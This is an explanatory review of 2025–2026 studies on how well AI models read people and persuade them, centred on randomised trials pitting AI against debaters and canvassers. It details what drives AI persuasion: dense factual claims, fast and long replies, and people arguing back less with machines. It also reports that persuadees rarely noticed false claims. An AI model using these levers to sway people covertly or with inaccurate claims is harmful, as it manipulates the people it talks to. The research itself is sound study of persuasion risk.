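A model that can pick the better of two replies may still write a bad one, so *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models write their own. In one scene, two former colleagues meet at a café. Alex left to start a company, which has just raised a large round of funding. Jamie stayed and now works weekends during a reorganisation. Jamie mentions answering emails at two in the morning, and the model must continue as Alex. It first writes what Alex thinks, sorting its guesses about both people into categories such as emotions, desires and beliefs. Then it writes what Alex says or does.

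The benchmark has 5,702 such scenes. Another language model wrote most of them by combining features such as the characters' relationship, whether their interests conflict and how formal the setting is. Annotators compared the responses of two unnamed models, judging the thinking and the behaviour separately and explaining each choice. At least three annotators judged each comparison, and their 17,676 votes produced a ranking of 15 models. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest, with similar scores. Length matters a lot on Reddit but made almost no difference here, where the longer response won 51 percent of comparisons.

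Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at acting than at understanding. Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments were about behaviour, and most of these comments were negative. Annotators complained that models failed to calm conflicts or bring matters to a real conclusion. This is some evidence for their view, but people may find more to say about a clumsy remark than about a mistaken guess at someone's beliefs.

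Social Arena can't measure a gap in social skill between models and people, because people took part only as judges. The judges might also have complained about a professional mediator's version of Alex's reply. The scene ends after one response, so it doesn't show how Jamie reacts.

On 152 comparisons of this material, each with four possible verdicts, AI judges agreed with human experts 43 to 45 percent of the time, while another human annotator agreed with the experts 84 percent of the time. This is a reason to distrust emotional-intelligence scores from AI judges.

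### Reading someone in a live chat

In a live conversation, the model can ask questions, and the other person can say whether its guesses were right. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) compared AI and professional human mediators at pre-mediation, the private talk that prepares one party for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students each imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests, and talked to a mediator for eight to ten minutes. In a sample exchange, a user refuses to dust or vacuum, then worries that the others will see this as just a way to avoid work. The mediator has to infer what matters to the user and how much.

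The AI system's guesses about preferences had a root-mean-square error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the human mediators. This is roughly the size of a typical miss, with large misses counting extra. The system ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so its lead is probably not due to exceptional ability. One part of the system only predicted preferences, while the human mediators also had to run a conversation. The samples were small and the dispute was mild, but the test compared the system directly with professionals.

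The AI system was less good at using what it learned. Thirty-seven percent of its messages affirmed what the user had said, compared with 19 percent of the human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the system then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a person rated them as less important, a change that should make compromise easier. With new instructions, the system affirmed users in only 17 percent of its messages, but in that second study the students' trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. Bergen and Kraus did not follow either group into a negotiation.

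### Voices and faces

Text leaves out hesitation, laughter and posture. Girard and colleagues tested how much these cues help by asking people and 26 models to judge from 20-second clips whether two speakers already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs were strangers. Every pair answered the same kind of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic didn't reveal whether they knew each other.

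Neither people nor models could tell from a transcript. With audio, the average person was right 56 percent of the time, a majority vote of the human raters 64 percent, and the best model 67 percent. With video as well, the average person rose to 61 percent and the majority vote to 72 percent, but the best model stayed at 67 percent. The differences between the best model and the majority vote were not statistically reliable. The clearer finding is that seeing the speakers helped people but not the strongest models.

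Models were further behind in a test of anticipating people's interactions with a robot. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) reports that five people watching video averaged 0.77 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best untrained model scored 0.57, the same score people got when they saw only moving stick figures. The test included recent models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, so newer models have not closed the gap.

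Models seem to have most trouble with what isn't directly visible. *VISTA* (2026) found that video models did better on physical interactions than on ones that required inferring an emotion. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) found that a Google model for robotics beat GPT-4o-mini at spotting a robot's errors but did worse at detailed social judgments. The trouble may be partly due to what video models learn to detect. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), a language model given written captions matched people's judgments of social scenes better than any of the video models did. Training a video model on human judgments helped.

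### Detecting lies

Lie detection is the one part of reading people where the human standard is very low. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that people are right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a typical item, someone makes a statement about a friend, and the judge has to decide whether the speaker really feels that way. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve studies of the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did best on this kind of item, judging 57.7 percent correctly.

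Programs trained to spot lies in text do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 years of studies and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them rather than training them further. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the review can't show whether the latest models are better.

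Much of the evidence behind that 74 percent comes from fake reviews rather than negotiations. In the most popular dataset, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers wrote the fake ones. A program can score well by recognising how crowd workers write, which would not help it catch a finance director bluffing about his budget. Accuracy fell by almost 5 points on average when researchers tested a program on a different dataset, and in some studies it fell to chance when the type of lie changed.

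### Why a high score may not transfer

A model can score well by favouring one answer. The best video model in FriendBench recognised 92 percent of the pairs of strangers but only 42 percent of the pairs who knew each other. In an office where nine pairs in ten know each other, it would be right about 47 percent of the time. The human majority vote, which recognised both groups about equally well, would still be right about 71 percent of the time. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found a similar problem in lie detection, where several advanced models did well on true statements and badly on lies because they tended to classify any statement as true. Tests therefore need to report accuracy separately for each kind of case.

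The threads in PERSO date from January 2024 to October 2025, so newer models may have trained on the posters' actual answers. Memorised answers would not help with items altered in the way the popcorn bag was.

Some questions don't have a single right answer. Even when Zamani and colleagues showed the three students what the poster had written, any two of them chose the same emotion only 70 to 75 percent of the time. A model's answer may therefore be reasonable even if it differs from the official one, and a match may mean the model has learned how Gemini tends to describe things. In Social Arena, all three annotators agreed on only 39 percent of comparisons.

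Finally, a model may identify a person's state of mind but fail to use it when predicting what she will do. For example, it may correctly state that a shopper can't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and then predict that she will complain before opening it. SimpleToM, a 2024 test that Wang and colleagues cite, was designed to expose this kind of failure.

### What would predict success in a live conversation

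A more useful test would collect guesses during a real interaction and check whether good guessers get better results. Suppose that 40 lawyers and several AI systems each negotiate 20 injury claims with human claims handlers. Halfway through each negotiation, the assessor asks about the handler's limit, as with the cyclist's lawyer, but this time asks for the probability that it is above £50,000. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if the limit is above £50,000 and 0 if it isn't. A guess of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the limit is above £50,000 and 0.49 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a trial lawyer, the question might be what the judge will ask next. If the question is about the handler's feelings, guesses can be compared with the handler's own report and the spread of answers from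 several observers.

The assessor then checks whether a negotiator's guesses in ten of the claims predict the settlements in the other ten. If they don't, the reading test measures something that matters little for this job. Pausing to ask for guesses may change how people negotiate, so some of the claims should run without a pause.

Even a strong correlation could arise because clever negotiators are good at both reading people and bargaining. To test whether reading itself matters, the assessor can tell a random half of the negotiators the handler's true limit. If their settlements improve a lot, poor reading was holding them back. If an AI system's settlements hardly change, its weakness is something other than reading. Some AI negotiators, for example, have accurate information about the other side's preferences but don't use it.

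## Running a persuasion trial against human experts

A persuasion trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to different conversations, measure their attitudes again and compare the groups. The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues is worth following in detail because it compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. It ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting the data. They published the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November. The revised title limits the claim to "text-based dialogue".

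### From the first rating to the second

Three of the experiments were about British policy. One participant's topic might be compulsory voting. Before the conversation, she answers three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average of her answers, say 40, is her initial attitude. Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to one careless click.

The software then assigns her at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an active control, in which an AI chats with her about a neutral topic. Random assignment should make the groups similar at the start in age, stubbornness and other traits. Human persuaders and AI systems worked in the same four-hour windows each day. If the AI systems had also worked overnight, their group would have contained more people who take surveys at night.

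Nobody tells the woman whether her partner is a person. The two alternate messages for at most ten turns, and she may leave after the second. Afterwards she answers the same three questions again.

Suppose a participant scores 40 before the persuasion attempt and 56 afterward. We can't attribute all 16 points to the persuader, because people rarely give the same answers twice. The control group shows how much attitudes drift without any argument. If control participants who started at 40 finish at 42 on average, the persuader's effect is about 14 points.

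Even with the control, participants who have just heard one side of a question for a quarter of an hour may guess which way the researchers expect them to move and answer accordingly. Participants who chatted about gardening can't guess this, so the trial may overstate the effect of persuasion. This should happen with AI and human persuaders alike, so it matters less for the difference between them.

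To combine thousands of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

final attitude = constant + *b* × initial attitude + issue + group + *c* × earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + error

The group term is the trial's result. It measures how far AI, or one kind of human persuader, moves people compared with the control. The issue term accounts for some questions being easier to shift people on than others, and the term for earlier conversations accounts for many persuadees coming back for several sessions. The persuader and persuadee terms adjust for differences between individuals, which are assumed to follow a bell curve around zero. For example, a gifted debater or an agreeable persuadee raises the final attitude in all of their conversations.

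### The human persuaders

The table shows who the AI systems competed against in the policy experiments. It leaves out the later round in which some of the debaters received coaching. AI's lead is the AI's effect minus its opponents' effect, in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey work | 8.2 |
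| Selected laypeople | 87 | Came through a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Competed at world championships; chose their issues, researched them and held about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Worked for a UK fundraising firm; saw the issues seven days in advance | 5.9 |

The canvassers earned £140 an hour, while persuadees earned about £12. The canvassers also competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople, and experts could win bonuses of £1,000. The pay and prizes gave the humans a reason to try, which is what critics usually say is missing from studies like this.

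A better complaint is that the humans got very little feedback. The debaters had about an hour and a half of practice conversations but didn't learn how persuasive they had been, and the selected laypeople learned only whether they had reached the next round. Canvassers at the door find out within minutes whether they have got a donation, but in the trial they argued about policy for hours without knowing what worked. The debaters did get feedback in the later coaching round, but there was little sign that they improved.

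The AI systems' lead over the debaters depends on which AI conversations are included. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, the lead was 6.0 points. This comparison is probably fairer, because random assignment makes groups alike only within an experiment. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that debaters are more persuasive than canvassers. The two groups took part in different experiments, months apart and against partly different AI models.

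Although the average effect was only a few points, it moved many people across the midpoint. Among people who started out opposed, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two groups, a good rule of thumb is

*n* per group = 16 × variance / difference²

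The variance is the square of the standard deviation of the final scores, and the difference is the smallest one the assessor wants to detect. The 16 comes from the standard error of a difference between two groups of *n* people each, which is √(2 × variance / *n*). For an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, that difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80 percent). Solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, which is rounded to 16.

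With a standard deviation of 20, the variance is 400. Detecting AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters takes 16 × 400 / 4.6², or about 302 people per group. Detecting a lead of 1 point takes 6,400 people per group. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Measuring participants' initial attitudes with three extra survey questions reduces the number of people the trial needs. If initial and final attitudes have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the initial attitude multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs about 154 people instead of 302.

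Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget and timetable allowed, instead of doing a calculation of this kind. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group. By the rule of thumb, with a standard deviation of 20 and no adjustment, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.5 points.

But the rule assumes that all the conversations are independent. As with the five lawyers who handled 100 claims, they aren't if the same persuader holds many of them. If each persuader holds *m* conversations, and a share ρ (rho) of the variance comes from differences between persuaders, the conversations are worth only

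total / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Say that ρ is 0.05. A thousand conversations are then worth about 833 if 200 persuaders hold five each, but only 290 if 20 persuaders hold fifty each. Asking those 20 to work longer hours barely helps, because however many conversations they hold, the total can't be worth more than 20 / 0.05, or 400. It is usually better to spend the money on more persuaders.

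This turned out to have very little effect on the trial, because the human persuaders differed so little from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their individual effects had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, and for the debaters the estimate was zero. They also found no individual who was more persuasive than AI. But the debaters held only about 18 conversations each. With a standard deviation of 20 points between conversations, one debater's average is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the researchers could easily have missed a debater who was two or three points better than the rest.

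The AI side has the same problem, though less obviously. Its thousands of conversations came from only six models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the older ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.6 and 4.1). The trial provides a lot of evidence about these models with the prompts the researchers gave them, but less about AI in general.

### Asking for money

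In the fourth experiment, the one with real money, persuadees decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with the control, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (95 percent confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). One point is a penny, so AI brought in nearly 15p more per person than the canvassers did. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 points higher after talking to AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 points more.

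Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That matches the ratio of the two estimates, but the canvassers' effect is very uncertain, which makes the ratio uncertain too. If the difference is 14.7 points, the ratio could be anywhere from about two to about eleven, depending on where in its interval the canvassers' true effect lies. The difference is much better established, at 11.3 to 18.1 points. The ratio is imprecise mainly because the control group had only 341 people, compared with 1,528 who talked to AI and 1,019 who talked to canvassers. An assessor who mainly wants to compare AI with people should put most of the sample in those two groups, as these researchers did, and report the difference rather than the ratio.

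This is the fairest test of the canvassers, who were raising money for a charity their firm knew well. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals doing their own jobs from the very best people, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person. The donation experiment comes fairly close to testing AI against the first group, except that the canvassers had to type, but it doesn't test AI against the second.

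### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the persuadees back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

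AI's lead over them was therefore 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Detecting a lead that small would take over 2,800 people per group by the simple formula. It was detectable here partly because many persuadees discussed more than one issue and the statistical model adjusted for initial attitudes.

AI kept about 14 percent of its effect and the human persuaders about 5 percent, although the second figure could easily be zero or several times higher. There was reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend not to last. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what the persuadees gave when they received another £1 about four and a half months later.

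The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results. But it may be the most important part of the trial for someone deciding whether to use such a system or worry about it. One conversation changed minds considerably that afternoon, but only a slight effect remained a year later. No one knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

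### Earlier trials

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 Americans took part in ten-minute debates between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant drew a side at random, such as for or against school uniforms, and debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

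Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 21.9 percent higher than in debates between two people, but the confidence interval ran from 16.2 percent lower to 77.3 percent higher. With the facts, the odds were 81.2 percent higher (confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). Salvi and colleagues also report this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 / 2.812.

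The study can't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although many people took it to show that. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data (*P* = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* that changed the figure to *P* = 0.07. GPT-4 with personal data still beat people who didn't have the data.

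The effects are also hard to compare with those of the later trial because participants had to argue for their own side as well as listen. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to end up more convinced of the side they had argued, and arguing for a position can itself strengthen a person's belief in it. The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, so the results can be used to rank the opponents, but they don't show how far any of them would have moved someone who was only listening.

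The human opponents earned a flat fee for taking part. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) offered human persuaders a bonus for doing well. Crowd workers took a quiz of ten two-option questions while a persuader tried to steer them by chat towards the right or the wrong answer. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders won £10 each, on top of a £5 fee. The expected bonus was only about £1.40, far less than £1,000, but quiz takers could also win £10, so both sides had something at stake.

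Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead of 7.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6) was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer. The lead started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question, perhaps because quiz takers noticed when Claude had confidently misled them. An assessor who stopped after one question would have reported nearly twice the average lead.

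A second model, DeepSeek v3, did about as well as people overall. Liu and colleagues reused the human results from the first study instead of recruiting new human persuaders, so the comparison isn't randomised.

The rule of thumb roughly matches their planning. They simulated the experiment a thousand times to find a sample size that would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. They settled on 750 quiz takers, of whom about 300 would talk to Claude and 300 to people. For a 90 percent chance, the 16 in the formula becomes 21, which gives 21 / 0.27², or 288 people per group.

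Both trials are among the seven studies combined in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). The researchers searched for studies up to May 2025 and found 12 usable comparisons between AI and people, with 17,422 participants. To put different outcomes on one scale, they divided each difference by the outcome's standard deviation and made a small correction for sample size, giving a measure called Hedges' *g*. The average was 0.02 in AI's favour (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which would be less than half a point on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20. AI's lead over the elite debaters would be a Hedges' *g* of 0.23.

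These results are compatible because they concern different settings and models. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used models from the GPT-3 family. Hölbling and colleagues also estimate that 76 percent of the variation among the 12 results reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average of 0.02 doesn't describe any particular system or setting very well.

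The causes of the variation are uncertain. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of it to the AI model, the topic and whether there was a conversation, and says this is why newer studies of frontier models in live chat find AI ahead. A statistical model with those three factors accounts for 82 percent of the variation, but it has six coefficients for 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe.

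AI systems have probably gone from matching humans at persuasion to clearly beating them, but no study has isolated that improvement. The models improved between 2024 and 2026, but the topics, prompts, payment and measure of persuasion also changed. Rerunning the 2026 trial with GPT-4 as one of the persuaders would show how much of the change is due to the models.

### Objections to the 2026 trial

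Between 3.5 and 5 percent of persuadees dropped out after being matched and before the final questions. In the first two experiments, more of them left the human groups than the AI group. If the dropouts were those human persuaders had moved most, AI's measured lead would be larger than its true lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues account for dropout with a worst-case calculation called Lee bounds. If 97 of every 100 people stay in the AI group and 94 in the human group, the researchers remove the surplus three from the AI group, choosing those who moved furthest towards the persuader, and compare the groups again. AI was still ahead after this kind of trimming, so dropout can't explain the result.

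The people being persuaded were also paid volunteers, and many had taken part several times. AI had a lead even in people's first sessions, so practice doesn't explain it. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently, and reanalysing data from the same volunteers can't show whether they do. Linch and Tadepalli both doubt that AI's advantage in studies has carried over to the outside world, and testing that requires field evidence.

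Persuadees may also realise that they are talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask theirs about this, but a partner who sends such long replies almost instantly is not hard to identify. In the quiz experiment, 91 percent of the people who talked to Claude recognised it as an AI. This may not matter much, because labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them less persuasive, according to a separate study that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Liu and colleagues found something similar by accident. About half of the quiz takers with a human partner thought their partner was an AI, and they were no less compliant than the others, although the comparison was too small to rule out a modest difference.

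The objection about pasting seems stronger. The platform disabled copying and pasting for everyone, so that no human persuader could paste in a chatbot's answers. It also stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues admit that this may have made people slower than they are in ordinary life, where a fundraiser can keep good answers ready for common questions. Speed matters because AI's lead seems to come largely from the amount of information it can deliver. A future trial could let each persuader write a file of passages under supervision before the first conversation, and paste only from that file.

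Hackenburg and colleagues concede most readily that their persuaders were strangers to the audience and communicated by text. They say that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. They partly defend the use of text, citing one study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing, and another in which high-quality listening added nothing to the effect of a video conversation. Both suggest that human persuaders gain less from moving from text to video than one might expect. But neither study compared people with AI or put the persuader in the same room as the person they were trying to convince.

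## Telling social skill apart from speed and volume

When an AI system out-persuades a debater, it may have understood its audience better, but it may also have known more, written more, or gained from what people assume about machines. The final scores would look the same in each case. To find out which advantage mattered, researchers remove one, leave the others alone as far as they can, and measure how much of the effect remains. The AI systems that beat the debaters sent long replies almost instantly, so the obvious advantage to remove first is throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time.

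### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by coaching the debaters and slowing the AI. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and read its prompt, and showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

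The debaters became a little more like the AI. Their messages grew by about ten words, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent. But there was little sign that this made them more persuasive.

Slowing the AI made much more difference. The researchers aimed for messages of 51 words sent after 92 seconds, close to the debaters' averages in the first experiment. The AI's messages actually ran to 55 words and were sent after 92 seconds. Under these limits, the AI systems tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted AI beat slowed AI by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), about the same as its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters.

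The delay was easy to set, because the software could simply hold each message back. Length was harder. Models that receive a target of 51 words tend to miss it, some by writing too much and others too little, so the researchers changed each model's target daily:

today's target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose *E* is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of its sample. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it hits that target from then on, its overall average will be 51.

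This method matches only the average length of messages. A human debater might answer a simple question in ten words and a difficult objection in a hundred, but a model aiming for 45 words every time can't vary its length as much.

The cap may also have made the AI's strategy less effective, because the researchers had prompted it to persuade by supplying information, which takes more words. With only 50 words, a model might do better to ask one well-chosen question, so an AI prompted for short messages might have beaten the debaters. The experiment also changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered. A pause of a minute and a half gives the persuadee time to think of objections, which could make the AI less persuasive even if its messages were still 294 words long. Testing all four combinations (long or short, instant or delayed) would separate the two effects.

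Persuadees' ratings of their partner suggest that the cap mainly removed information. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. The drop in feeling understood still isn't trivial. Shorter replies leave less room to acknowledge what someone said before answering it, so the slowed AI may also have seemed less attentive. Or people may have rated it lower on all four measures because it had convinced them less.

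### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it fits more fact-checkable claims into a conversation. They call the number of such claims claim density. A program extracted the claims from each persuader's messages and checked them by searching the web. Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and slowed AI about 12. Across 13 conditions, which covered the human groups and the different AI models and versions, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect (*R*² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

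Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker fit, with an *R*² of 0.75. Persuadees were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with persuadees' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An assessor should therefore check the claims before attributing a high score to knowledge.

Even a very good fit across 13 averages doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion, because nobody randomly varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Conditions with more claims also had longer messages and often used different AI models. In a statistical model that included both words and claims, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but something else that increases with the number of claims could still be responsible. Some of the influence may also run the other way, because an interested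 person asks questions that draw out more claims, and she may have been readier to change her mind from the start. Averages also hide most of the differences between people, so the number of claims could explain very little about why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

The coached debaters don't fit the pattern well. They tied with the slowed AI while making well under half as many claims, between four and five per conversation if their 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54 percent increase. Going from 12 claims to 37 appeared to add about four points, so going from under five to 12 should have given the slowed AI a clear lead. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or responded better to the person, or claims matter less than the fit suggests. With slowed AI included in the analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (95 percent confidence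 interval −0.1 to 3.0). This is weak evidence that people have an advantage in something other than information, though it may be the best in the trial.

### Taking the facts away

Removing facts is a better test than counting them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed, varying its instructions between groups. They also warned one group that the AI would try to change their minds.

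| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs rather than persuades | 11.6 |
| AI keeps replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly worse than the standard one. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead, but these didn't make up for the loss. Its instructions ruled out facts, sources and logical argument together, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered most.

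The short version used half as many words with no detectable loss of effect, but it kept about two thirds of its claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2) and mostly cut friendly remarks. The slowed AI in the British trial lost about four fifths of its words and two thirds of its claims, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The topics differ too. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory for one particular reason may need only the fact that answers that reason, while no single fact settles whether voting should be compulsory.

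In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message. The message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect (95 percent credible interval 58 to 101). Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on skilful replies over several turns, although the message did draw on the person's stated reasons for believing the theory.

### Personalisation and confident language

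Several studies have found little or no clear benefit from tailoring AI's arguments to each person, although many people expected AI to persuade this way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. The corrected GPT-4 debate experiment doesn't establish a benefit from personal data either.

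These findings are easy to over-interpret because "personalised" has several meanings. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes between signalling that a message is meant for the reader, giving her feedback about herself, and matching the content to what drives her behaviour. Knowing a person's age and political party may add little when the AI can already read her objections in the chat. The small effect of personal data is therefore weak evidence about how much it helps to pay attention to her.

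A mismatch test would measure more directly how much a persuader gains from reading a person's reasons. Participants write down why they hold a view, and a persuader reads their reasons and writes each of them a message. Half of the messages then go to the people they were written for, and half go to other people with the same initial attitude on the same issue. If the messages work equally well on both groups, the persuader gained nothing from reading the reasons.

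Social technique doesn't seem to have helped human persuaders much in text. In the British trial, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the rest, but persuaders chose their own approach and may have used these techniques with more stubborn people. In an earlier comparison with GPT-4, described in UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), people were better at asking questions, but the AI wrote eight sentences to their two and offered concrete help, such as naming vegan brands.

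Warmth can also change how people feel about a chatbot without changing what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

AI may also be more persuasive because it sounds more certain. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used them more than people did, and this difference accounted for about 1.4 points of its roughly eight-point lead. But Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, though this estimate was so uncertain that the true contribution could have been zero. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the British trial,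 AI used fewer maximizers than people did, and adjusting for confident language didn't reduce its lead. Sounding certain may have helped Claude in a quiz with right and wrong answers, but it can't explain AI's advantage in general.

### What people believe about their partner

The audience may also behave differently with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and changed their minds more.

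Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine, whose position they think is fixed. On this account, arguing leads people to come up with reasons for their own view, which makes them harder to persuade. Three further tests fit this explanation. AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, and when they had the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when they received a message they couldn't answer.

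Conversations with real human persuaders provide similar evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people rejected or contradicted an AI persuader in 29.2 percent of conversations and a human one in 38.9 percent. In this study the messages differed as well as the partner, so people may have objected more to the human persuaders because the humans' arguments were worse.

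Two other experiments that changed only the label don't show an AI advantage. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told 955 people that their partner was either an AI or an "expert" and found no significant difference. However, only 45 percent of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

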